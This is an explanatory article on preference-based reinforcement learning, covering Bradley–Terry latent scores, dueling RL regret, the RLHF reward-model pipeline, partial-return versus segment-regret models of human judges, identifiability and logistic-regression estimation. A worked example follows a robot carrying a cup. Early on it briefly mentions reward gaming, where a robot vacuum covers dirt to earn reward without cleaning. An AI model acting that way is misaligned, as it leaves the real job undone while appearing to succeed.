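# Preference-based reinforcement learning with a latent score: estimation, sample complexity and comparison with reward modelling

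## Comparing trajectories instead of scoring them

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, learns how to behave from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward after each step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In the preference-based version, instead of receiving a reward, the agent has to work out what a judge wants. The judge, usually a person, repeatedly picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the agent learns from these choices.

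Scoring trajectories requires somebody to write a reward function, and few people can do this well. A judge who only compares trajectories does not have to supply numerical rewards, penalties or trade-offs. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the difficulty of writing a reward function to four problems. First, an agent may collect reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, a reward usually has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define the goal, and these purposes can conflict. Third, some events, such as the death of a patient in a treatment-planning problem, call for an infinitely bad reward, which standard algorithms cannot process, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite penalty. Fourth, when a task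 has several aims, the designer must set a numerical trade-off between them, often without knowing what it should be.

### A robot with a cup

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of water from a counter to a table. The short route crosses a thick rug in two moves, and the robot spills the water on 30% of crossings. The long route goes around the rug in three moves and never causes a spill. Each episode, or attempt, lasts H = 3 steps, so after the short route the robot spends the third step standing at the table.

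The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, where the robot is and whether the cup is still full), a set of actions (which way to move), a starting state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, such as how the robot reached the rug. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A trajectory, written τ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. The rug policy can produce two trajectories, a dry crossing and a spill, while the floor policy always produces the same one.

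Suppose first that a designer has written rewards for this task: −1 for every move, +5 for reaching the table and −4 for a spill. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards.

| Trajectory | How often it occurs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug, cup still full | 70% of episodes under the rug policy | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Round by the floor, cup still full | Every episode under the floor policy | 5 − 3 = 2 |
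| Across the rug, water spilled | 30% of episodes under the rug policy | 5 − 2 − 4 = −1 |

The expected value of a policy is its average return over many episodes. For the rug policy this is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.8, and for the floor policy it is 2. The floor policy is therefore better, even though the best single trajectory crosses the rug.

### One bit per comparison

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) sets out a protocol in which the learner receives no rewards and learning proceeds in T rounds. In each round, the learner chooses two policies and runs each for one episode. The judge sees the two resulting trajectories and returns a single bit, which is 1 if the judge prefers the first trajectory and 0 if the judge prefers the second. The bit does not indicate how large the difference was or which of the H steps determined the preference.

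To learn anything from such bits, one needs an assumption about how they relate to quality. Pacchiano and colleagues suppose that every trajectory has a latent score s(τ), a real number which is "neither known nor queryable", and that the judge's choices depend on it as follows:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)).

Here τ₁ ≻ τ₂ means that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂, and σ is the link function, a curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. It rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the difference is zero. The usual choice is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the preference model that results is the Bradley–Terry model. One can also write it without the difference:

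P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = e^(s(τ₁)) / (e^(s(τ₁)) + e^(s(τ₂))).

Let the robot's latent score equal the return in the table, although Pacchiano and colleagues require only that the score be linear in known features of the whole trajectory. Two dry crossings of the rug have the same score, so the judge picks either with probability 0.5. A dry crossing scores 1 more than the floor route, so the judge prefers the quicker dry crossing with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The floor route scores 3 more than a spill, which gives a probability of about 0.95. The judge's inconsistency is useful because its frequency reveals how far apart the scores are, whereas a judge who always preferred the higher score would reveal only the order of the three trajectories.

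A learner that skips the scores and keeps whichever policy wins more comparisons picks the wrong route in this example. The rug trajectory is dry 70% of the time and then beats the floor trajectory with probability 0.73; the other 30% of the time it contains a spill and wins with probability 0.05. The rug policy therefore wins about 53% of the comparisons, although its expected score is lower. A spill lowers the score far more than a dry crossing raises it, but a lost comparison counts as one loss whatever the margin. To find the policy with the highest expected score, a learner has to estimate the scores and then average them. Pacchiano and colleagues define a preference probability between policies as σ(s(π₁) − s(π₂)), where s(π) is the expected score of policy π. For the rug against the floor, this is σ(−0.2), or about 45%, which differs from the 53% rate at which a judge who sees single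 trajectories would choose the rug.

### Regret, episodes and queries

Theorists measure the cost of learning in several ways. Regret is the total shortfall in score of the policies that the learner plays over the T rounds, compared with always playing the best policy π\*. Because each round involves two policies, Pacchiano and colleagues average their shortfalls:

R_T = Σₜ [2s(π\*) − s(πₜ¹) − s(πₜ²)] / 2.

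A round that compares the rug policy with the floor policy adds (4 − 1.8 − 2)/2 = 0.1 to the robot's regret. Running the rug policy twice adds 0.2. Running the floor policy twice adds nothing, but the comparison gives no information, because the judge is equally likely to prefer either of two identical trajectories, whatever their scores. A learner that never improves accumulates regret in proportion to T. The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

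Regret is a suitable measure for a system that is in use while it learns, because every bad episode does some harm. Where only the final policy matters, the natural measure is sample complexity, the number of episodes or recorded trajectories needed to find a policy whose expected score is within ε of the best. Since the two routes differ by 0.2, either is acceptable at ε = 0.3, but only the floor is acceptable at ε = 0.1. Sample complexity guarantees normally hold with a stated high probability, because an unlucky run of episodes or answers can mislead any learner.

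Query complexity is the number of comparisons the judge must answer. The protocol above uses two episodes for each comparison, but a learner can use a different ratio. A robot can cross the rug a thousand times and learn that 30% of crossings end in a spill without asking the judge. It needs the judge only to learn how bad a spill is compared with one extra move. Recorded trajectories can also be reused in several comparisons, since ten trajectories make 45 possible pairs.

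Episodes use machine time, often in simulation, while comparisons use human attention, which is scarcer. Adding the two counts together would hide whether an algorithm saves machine time or human attention. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged it impractical to use human feedback directly as the reward in systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they designed their method to show people less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2020 algorithm whose guarantee bounds environment steps and preference queries separately.

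### Origins

The idea of inferring a hidden scale from inconsistent choices comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered an observer who compares lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting specimens or children's drawings, and who sometimes changes their answer about the same pair. Thurstone supposed that the observer's reaction to each specimen varies between occasions, so that the share of judgments in favour of one specimen measures its distance from the other. In the simplest version of the law, where all reactions vary equally and independently, the distance is √2 times the z-score for that share, so a share of 76% means a distance of about one unit. Thurstone did not claim that the scale exists physically and called it "at best an artificial construct".

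Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that the interest arose from sensory testing, where people judge taste or smell more easily when they have few samples in front of them. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive "worth" and set the probability of choosing item i over item j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where π is worth, not a policy. Writing each worth as e^s gives the logistic formula above. In one of their examples, two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same model in 1929 for chess results. Bradley reports that Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve give very similar results in applications.

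Both lines of work analyse existing comparisons. In 2009 computer scientists added the question of which comparisons to make next. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted a search engine to improve while people were using it. Users' satisfaction with a page of results is hard to score, but if the engine mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page, clicks indicate which method users prefer. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, without states or later consequences. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner observes only which of two options wins. Yue and Joachims already assumed an unobserved value function, with a link function applied to differences in value. They defined regret as the sum, over the rounds, of how far the share of users who would prefer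 the best method to the chosen ones exceeds one half. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, a companion paper by Yue, Broder and colleagues, deals with a finite list of options and gives the taste of food as another example of something people can compare reliably but not readily score.

Reinforcement learning adds states, and actions whose effects show up only several steps later. Two papers at the same European conference in 2011 brought preferences into this setting. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a candidate policy and an expert rank it against earlier ones. Their algorithm estimated a policy's return from the rankings, used the estimate to build new candidates, and repeated the cycle. They tested it on one robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues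 (2011) started from preferences between actions, so that the learner ranks the actions available in a state instead of computing a value for each. A year later, *APRIL* modified the robot cycle so that the agent selects which new policy to demonstrate. The motivating case was swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the target behaviour but can still rank what the robots do.

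These early systems worked on small problems. Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. They replaced whole trajectories with segments, clips one to two seconds long that people could compare within a few seconds. They treated the learned reward as a "latent factor" behind the human choices and likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

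Theory came after the experiments. A first regret analysis for trajectory preferences appeared in 2019. It assumed that the score is a sum of per-step rewards, and its guarantee was asymptotic, describing only the limit of very many rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues then gave bounds for a finite number of rounds and dropped the requirement that the score be a sum over steps. Without that requirement, the best action may depend on earlier steps, for example when the judge cares whether the robot finishes on the route it began. The learner therefore has to compete with policies that use the whole history of the episode.

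### The reward-model pipeline

Wirth and colleagues sort preference-based methods by what they fit to the judge's answers. Some adjust a policy directly, some fit a model that predicts which of two options the judge will prefer, and some fit a utility function, a numerical score for behaviour. The usual practice today is of the utility-function kind, and it has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. People look at pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer.
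2. Fit a reward model. This is normally a neural network that assigns a number to behaviour. Training adjusts it until the Bradley–Terry formula, with the network's numbers as scores, predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.
3. Train a policy to maximise the model's output. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm runs with the network's number in the place of the missing reward.

For the robot with the cup, the first step would collect choices between dry crossings, spills and trips across the floor. If all went well, the second would put the scores for a dry crossing and a floor trip about 1 apart, and those for a floor trip and a spill about 3 apart. In the third, the robot would learn by trial how often the rug causes a spill and settle on the floor route.

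Christiano and colleagues ran the steps at the same time. Human raters compared new trajectories from the policy as it improved, while the reward model was trained on their answers and the policy was trained on the updated model's rewards. Their network assigned a reward to each observation-action pair, and a clip's score was the sum of these rewards. Raters could also call two clips equally good, which the program recorded as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case it discarded the pair.

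When applied to language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard form. The prompt is the state and the complete response is the action, so in many treatments an episode is a single step. Before collecting any comparisons, developers fine-tune the model on responses written by people. They often build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Finally, they train the policy to maximise this number minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues also cover one-stage methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization, that train the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

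## What the latent score measures, and what comparisons reveal of it

The Bradley–Terry formula relates a judge's choices to differences in a latent score, but it does not specify what the score measures. One judge may add up what the robot achieved in a clip, while another looks for mistakes. Both can follow the formula and still choose different clips. A learner that assumes the wrong kind of score can learn the wrong policy, however many comparisons it collects.

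### Sums over steps and features of the whole trajectory

Most work on preferences takes the latent score to be the return, a sum of per-step rewards. A segment's score is then its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Additive scores are convenient because standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward at every step. They also keep the best policy simple, because the agent's best next action depends on its current state and how many steps remain, but not on how it got there.

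Pacchiano and colleagues use a more general form. A feature map φ turns each trajectory into a list of d known numbers, and a weight vector w\* holds d unknown weights:

s(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w\*⟩ = φ₁(τ)w₁\* + … + φ_d(τ)w_d\*.

For the robot with the cup, three features are enough: the number of moves, whether the robot reached the table, and whether it spilled the water. Weights of −1, 5 and −4 give the returns of 3, 2 and −1 in the earlier table. This score is additive because each feature is a sum over steps, but the linear model also allows features that are not sums over steps.

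Suppose a robot enters a room through door A or door B with equal probability, and the judge wants it to leave by the same door. A single feature, equal to 1 when the two doors match and 0 otherwise, captures this preference, but no set of per-step rewards can. With per-step rewards, the trajectories A–A and B–B would have the same combined score as A–B and B–A, because each pair contains every entrance and every exit once. The judge's scores add up to 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The robot's state inside the room is the same whichever door it used, so a policy based only on the current state picks the matching door half the time. The best policy also uses the entrance door and always picks the match.

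There are far more policies with memory than without, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only policies that are optimal for some score of the linear form. A finite set of policies can approximate all of these, and the logarithm of its size grows only polynomially, which is slow enough for their regret bounds.

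### A judge with a hidden state

The linear model assumes that the learner knows which features matter. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*. In their example, a person reads text from a language model, and the reader's mood or confidence in the text shifts from one passage to the next. The reader's final verdict depends on these shifts, but the learner sees only the text.

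In one model, the judge has an internal state u_h at step h, whose distribution can depend on the whole history so far, including earlier internal states. The reward at that step is r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h), and the learner observes s_h and a_h but never u_h. The judge may respond at several points during an episode instead of only at the end. When the judge compares two trajectories, each response depends on the difference between their rewards at that point.

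Kausik and colleagues prove that replacing the internal state with its distribution given the visible history does not change the expected score of any policy, so the learner does not have to recover the state itself. For their algorithms, they also assume that the visible history determines the internal state through a rule the learner does not know. The score is then a function of the trajectory again, and the linear model is the special case in which the internal state is the number ⟨φ(τ), w\*⟩.

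Kausik and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a combination lock. Someone turns one dial after another and listens for clicks, but a dial clicks only if every digit so far is correct, and sometimes the click is too faint to hear. The value of a digit therefore depends on all the digits before it. A learner could treat the whole history as the state, but its guarantee would then include a term that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their algorithms for the general problem replace this term with one that is polynomial in the numbers of steps, states and actions, plus terms for the complexity of the possible rewards and internal-state rules.

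### Scoring decisions instead of results

All the scores so far measure what happened. A judge may instead ask whether the agent chose well, given what it could have known. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, formalise this with two standard quantities. V\*(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the best policy. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the best policy afterwards. The shortfall of one action is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The sum of the shortfalls over a segment is the segment's regret, and the latent score is minus this sum:

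s(segment) = −Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)].

In this field, "regret" already means the learner's total shortfall over T rounds, so we use "segment regret" for the quantity that Knox and colleagues define.

At the counter, the robot with the cup has V\* = 2, the value of the floor route. Stepping onto the rug has Q\* = 1.8, so the regret of that step is 0.2. Once the robot is on the rug, continuing is optimal, so its later moves add no regret. Whether the water then spills is random, but the segment regret is 0.2 either way.

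| Trajectory | Return | Change in expected return | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug, cup still full | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Round by the floor, cup still full | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Across the rug, water spilled | −1 | −3 | 0.2 |

Someone who judges by return prefers a dry crossing to the floor route with probability 0.73. Someone who judges by segment regret prefers the floor route with probability σ(0.2), or about 0.55, whether or not the crossing was dry. The rug policy therefore wins 45% of comparisons under segment regret, against 53% under return, so counting wins under segment regret correctly picks the floor route as the better one.

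The middle column, the change in expected return, is a compromise that *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate model. It is the partial return plus V\* at the end of the segment, minus V\* at its start. Unlike segment regret, it gives credit for good luck. When actions have deterministic results, it is exactly minus the segment regret.

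Return and segment regret can disagree even without chance events if the judge sees only part of an episode. Suppose the judge compares two clips of the robot's first step, one in which it stands still at the counter and one in which it sets off along the floor. Standing still has a partial return of 0 and setting off has −1, so a judge who goes by partial return prefers the idle robot with probability 0.73. But the idle robot has only two steps left, enough for the rug but not for the floor, so the best return it can expect has dropped from 2 to 1.8. Standing still therefore has a segment regret of 0.2, while setting off has 0, so a judge who goes by segment regret is more likely to prefer setting off. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has lost nothing yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape and has been penalised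 for it. Partial return favours the car heading for the wall, while segment regret favours the one that escaped.

V\* and Q\* require the judge to know the best policy, and people often do not. Some papers still assume that the judge looks ahead, but require less knowledge. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) adds the judge's own estimate of the reward after the last state to the partial return, and calls the sum the bootstrapped return. It shows that a learner can still infer the judge's goals whatever the judge believes about the future. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model and calls its two parts realised and anticipated reward. A learner that fits partial returns to choices made this way confuses anticipated reward with realised reward, and so treats a promising position as valuable in itself.

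*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that the judge extrapolates the policy on display instead of the best one. The score is the discounted reward in the segment plus the expected future reward under that policy, with a bounded error in case the judge misestimates. For example, a viewer who sees a robot walk towards a goal can expect it to continue without knowing the best route. This requires less of the judge, but the paper's robot-control experiments use simulated judges that follow the assumed model, so they do not indicate whether people judge this way.

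### What people appear to judge by

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and segment regret as predictors of human preferences. Their subjects played a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1, and a roadblock cost $1. The researchers taught subjects these rules and had them drive the van themselves. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Because the subjects learned the rewards in advance, the researchers could compute both scores for every segment and check which one predicted the choices.

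The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They discarded 58 for poor answers to a comprehension survey and another 35 for preferring at least once to hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. The researchers measured fit by cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual choice. Giving both options equal probability produces a loss of 0.69. On held-out choices, the partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the segment regret model had a loss of 0.57.

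Segment regret therefore predicted better than partial return, but neither model predicted well. With a loss of 0.57, segment regret typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice the person made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. A second analysis more firmly supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards in a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

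The researchers also learned reward functions from the human choices and trained policies on them. When they split the data into small sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the segment-regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With larger sets, both models always did. The partial-return model reached this level only after the researchers collected a second batch of pairs chosen to help it. With the first batch alone, it produced policies worse than random driving. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs in that first batch on which the two models disagree, so the size of the gap depends partly on their selection. The van's moves also had deterministic outcomes, so the experiment cannot separate segment regret from the change in expected return.

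Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people judge clips instead of changing the model. In one experiment, with about 40 subjects per group, they showed either the partial return or the segment regret next to each clip, without telling people to use it. In another, with ten subjects per group, they taught people to calculate one of the two. Both interventions moved choices significantly towards the intended score. When people learned the method in one game and then judged clips from another, only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, since segment regret is harder to calculate. Rewording the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some scores and settings.

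These results make it doubtful that people have one fixed way of scoring clips that researchers could find with a better model. The instructions and the display influence which score a judge uses. Someone who plans to fit partial returns can therefore improve the data by training judges to add up rewards. But better agreement with the model did not always improve learning. After the training experiment, reward functions fitted to the partial-return group's choices performed comparatively poorly.

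### The policy behind the clip

Segment regret scores each action as if the agent would act perfectly from then on. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that recorded clips usually come from imperfect policies. They replace Q\*(s, a) with Q^π(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π, the policy that produced the clip, so the score of a step becomes Q^π(s, a) − V\*(s).

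Consider again a clip of the robot's first move along the floor. If the robot goes on to the table, the step scores 2 − 2 = 0. If the robot's policy is to stop after one move and stand there until the episode ends, the expected return is −1 and the same step scores −1 − 2 = −3. The formula that Knox and colleagues use gives 0 in both cases. (Cho and colleagues also add a bonus for randomness to the return, left out here.)

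The distinction matters most when a dataset mixes clips from several policies without recording which policy produced each clip. Suppose a good policy gets good results from some state and a weak policy gets poor results from the same state. A learner that assumes all behaviour is perfect can explain the difference only as chance in the environment, so it draws wrong conclusions about how the environment works. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch, and they address it by labelling each clip with its policy. They prove that the score then splits into two terms, the log-probability that the best policy assigns to the observed action and, subtracted from it, a measure of how far the clip's policy will later stray from the best policy. Both terms depend only on policies, so the learner can train a policy on the comparisons without first fitting a reward.

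Experiments compared the labelled method with others on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using four kinds of dataset for each, for a total of 24 settings. The labelled method had the highest average success rate in 14 settings, a method that first learns a reward function in nine, and plain imitation of the preferred segments in one. The most similar method, contrastive preference learning, also trains a policy directly but assumes perfect continuation. The labelled method outperformed it in 22 settings, with the widest gap, 84% to 18%, on a bin-picking task with data from mixed policies and few comparisons.

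When the researchers did not know which policy had produced a clip, they assumed one that always takes the actions seen in it. This did little harm when all the data came from similar policies, but much more when the policies were mixed. The comparisons came from a program that scored segments by estimated regret, not from people. The experiment therefore supports the value of policy labels when comparisons are based on regret, but a person who watches two short clips may not know what either robot would do next.

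### What unlimited comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose now that a latent score exists, that the learner knows the link function, and that the judge will answer any comparison as often as the learner likes. The learner can then measure each preference probability exactly and invert the link to obtain a difference in scores:

s(τ₁) − s(τ₂) = σ⁻¹(P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂)).

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so an additive constant remains unknown. If all the judge's scores were 10 points higher, the judge would still give each answer with the same probability as before. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because adding 10 to every score also adds 10 to every policy's expected score.

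Comparisons reveal the scale of the score only if the learner knows how consistent the judge is. Write the preference probability as σ(β(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂))), where a larger β means a more consistent judge. The Bradley–Terry formula sets β to 1. If β is unknown, doubling the scores and halving β leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons reveal only the product of β and the score differences. Doubling all scores does not change which policy is best.

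Perfect consistency is much more damaging, because a perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order of the trajectories, which may not determine the best policy. If the penalty for a spill were 3 points instead of 4, the order would still be dry crossing, floor, spill. But the spilled trajectory would score 0, and the rug policy would be worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1, more than the 2 for the floor. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove in general that noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry type reveal more about the score than noiseless ones. They add that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise do not reveal the size of differences.

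Skalse and colleagues also work out what comparisons reveal about per-step rewards when the score is a return. Comparisons of complete trajectories depend only on the total reward, so they don't determine how it is divided among the steps. Suppose the robot receives 2 points on leaving the counter and 3 on reaching the table, instead of 5 on reaching the table. Every completed trip has the same return under both schemes, so no comparison of completed trips can distinguish them. The general form of this change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies the weight of a future reward for each step of delay. The additions cancel along the way, and it has been known since 1999 that they never change which policies are optimal.

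Comparisons of segments can determine how the reward is divided among steps. Under the original scheme, a judge who compares partial returns prefers the clip of the idle robot to that of the robot setting off. With 2 points for leaving the counter, setting off has a partial return of +1 and the preference reverses. Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges compare all possible segments, of every length, the answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. These comparisons include single steps against an empty segment, which scores zero and so fixes the zero point of the rewards.

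Real studies usually show segments of equal length, and then a constant in the per-step reward can escape detection. If every step earns an extra c points, two segments of L steps each gain cL, and the difference between them does not change. Whether this matters depends on how episodes end. In the original task every episode lasts three steps, so every trajectory gains 3c and the floor route remains the best. Suppose instead that an episode ends when the robot reaches the table, after two steps by the rug and three by the floor. The values of the two routes become

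- rug: 1.8 + 2c
- floor: 2 + 3c

The floor is better with c = 0, but with c = −0.5 the rug is worth 0.8 and the floor 0.5, so the robot should risk the spill to save a step. A learner cannot find out which of these rewards is the true one by comparing equal-length segments within the trips. If episodes have no time limit and c = 2, each move earns 1 point instead of costing 1, and the robot earns the most by never arriving. Comparing complete trips by the two routes would reveal c, because their lengths differ.

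Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments, and they suggest that it partly explains why researchers so often force all episodes to the same length. They prove that partial returns may also fail to identify the best policy in two other situations, when choices are noiseless and when segments are a single step long and the discount factor is unknown. A single-step segment contains no delayed reward, so choices between such segments carry no information about how much delay matters.

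Preferences based on segment regret can identify the optimal policies. Suppose that the judge compares every pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often, chooses the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and splits evenly when the regrets are equal. Then any reward function and discount factor that fit the choices as well as possible have exactly the same optimal policies as the true ones. This is because regret is never negative and is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments are exactly those made up of optimal actions. Together, these segments show every optimal action in every state, which determines the optimal policies. The proof uses only the ranking, so it needs no particular link function and also applies to noiseless judges.

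The theorem is strong because it assumes that the judge knows so much. Someone who can rank segments by regret already recognises optimal actions, so the learner only has to infer them from the rankings. A judge who ranks by partial return needs to know only what is good or bad about the events in the clip, and the learner has to do the planning.

Judging by regret also hides information that the learner may need when conditions change. A spill lowers the return by 4 points and happens on 30% of crossings, so spills take away an average of 1.2 points per crossing. If the judge instead disliked every crossing by 1.2 points and did not mind spills, stepping onto the rug would still have a regret of 0.2, and the judge's answers would be the same. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a data source depends on the reward only through Q-values, a reward function can match it perfectly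 in one environment and still be arbitrarily wrong in another wherever the transition probabilities differ. If somebody puts a lid on the cup and only 5% of crossings end in a spill, the rug is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) = 2.8, and the robot should take it. A learner that had inferred the 1.2-point dislike would still value the rug at 1.8 and go round by the floor. Comparisons by return would have prevented the error, because only a judge who minds spills would prefer a dry crossing to a wet one.

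## Estimating the score from comparisons

A judge answers only a limited number of comparisons, so the win rates in the data differ by chance from the true preference probabilities. The usual way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

### Three items and 200 comparisons

Suppose a judge compares A with B 100 times and prefers A 73 times, then compares B with C 100 times and prefers B 73 times. Nobody compares A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choices between A and B are most probable when σ(gap) = 0.73, so the estimated score gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27), or about 0.23. The estimate and standard error are the same for the gap between B and C.

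Because all three scores lie on one scale, the gaps can be added, which gives an estimated gap of 1.99 between A and C. The errors in the two gaps are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the sum is 0.23 × √2, or about 0.32. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C in σ(1.99) ≈ 88% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 93%.

This prediction about a pair that nobody compared depends entirely on the assumption of a single score. A direct test would also need only about half as many comparisons, since comparing A with C 100 times would measure the gap with a standard error of 0.31, about as precise as the 200 indirect comparisons. When the gap is larger than about 3.3, however, comparing each with an item halfway between them takes fewer comparisons in total, because a judge's choices give little information about the gap when they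 are nearly certain.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

An agent can produce far too many trajectories to estimate a separate score for each. The linear model s(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w\*⟩ reduces the task to estimating d weights. For comparison i, let xᵢ = φ(τᵢ¹) − φ(τᵢ²) be the difference between the two trajectories' features, and let oᵢ be 1 if the judge prefers the first and 0 otherwise. The score gap is ⟨xᵢ, w\*⟩, so the judge prefers the first trajectory with probability σ(⟨xᵢ, w\*⟩).

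Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded answers gives the likelihood of a candidate weight vector w. Pacchiano and colleagues take the logarithm and subtract a penalty for large weights, whose strength is λ:

L(w) = Σᵢ [oᵢ log σ(⟨xᵢ, w⟩) + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − σ(⟨xᵢ, w⟩))] − (λ/2)‖w‖².

This is the objective of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs, which here are the feature differences. The model is unusual only in having no intercept, which would represent a judge who favours whichever trajectory comes first. Swapping the two trajectories flips the sign of xᵢ and reverses the answer oᵢ, so without an intercept the likelihood stays the same.

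Liu and colleagues describe reward models for language models in the same way. Here φ is the network's internal summary of the prompt and response, made up of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers usually train the whole network, so φ changes during training. The linear model's guarantees assume a fixed φ, so they do not carry over directly.

The robot's three features are moves, arrival at the table and spill. Comparing a dry crossing with a floor trip gives x = (−1, 0, 0), and comparing a floor trip with a spill gives x = (1, 0, −1). The middle entry is always zero because every trajectory reaches the table, so these comparisons contain no information about the weight of 5 for reaching it, and the penalty sets the estimate of that weight to zero. This does no harm when choosing between the two routes, but it would if the learner had to consider policies that never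 reach the table.

To find the best w, one follows the gradient of L. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), most terms cancel and leave

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (oᵢ − σ(⟨xᵢ, w⟩)) xᵢ − λw.

Each comparison adds a term to the gradient along xᵢ, with size proportional to the probability of the opposite answer under the current weights. If the first trajectory has a 95% chance of winning under those weights, a win contributes 0.05xᵢ and a loss contributes −0.95xᵢ. At the maximum, these terms and the gradient of the penalty sum to zero. In the three-item example without a penalty, this means that the predicted number of wins, 100σ(gap), equals the recorded 73.

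Differentiating again and reversing the sign gives the curvature,

M(w) = Σᵢ σ′(⟨xᵢ, w⟩) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI,

where xᵢxᵢᵀ is the d × d table of products of the entries of xᵢ, and I is the identity matrix. With a positive λ, the curvature is positive in every direction. L therefore has a single peak, and gradient methods can't get stuck on a lower one.

Curvature also measures how precisely the weights are estimated. If L falls steeply on both sides of its peak, only a narrow range of weights fits the data well. In large samples, M⁻¹ approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights. For the gap between A and B, the curvature without a penalty is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7, so the standard error is 1/√19.7, or about 0.23, as given earlier.

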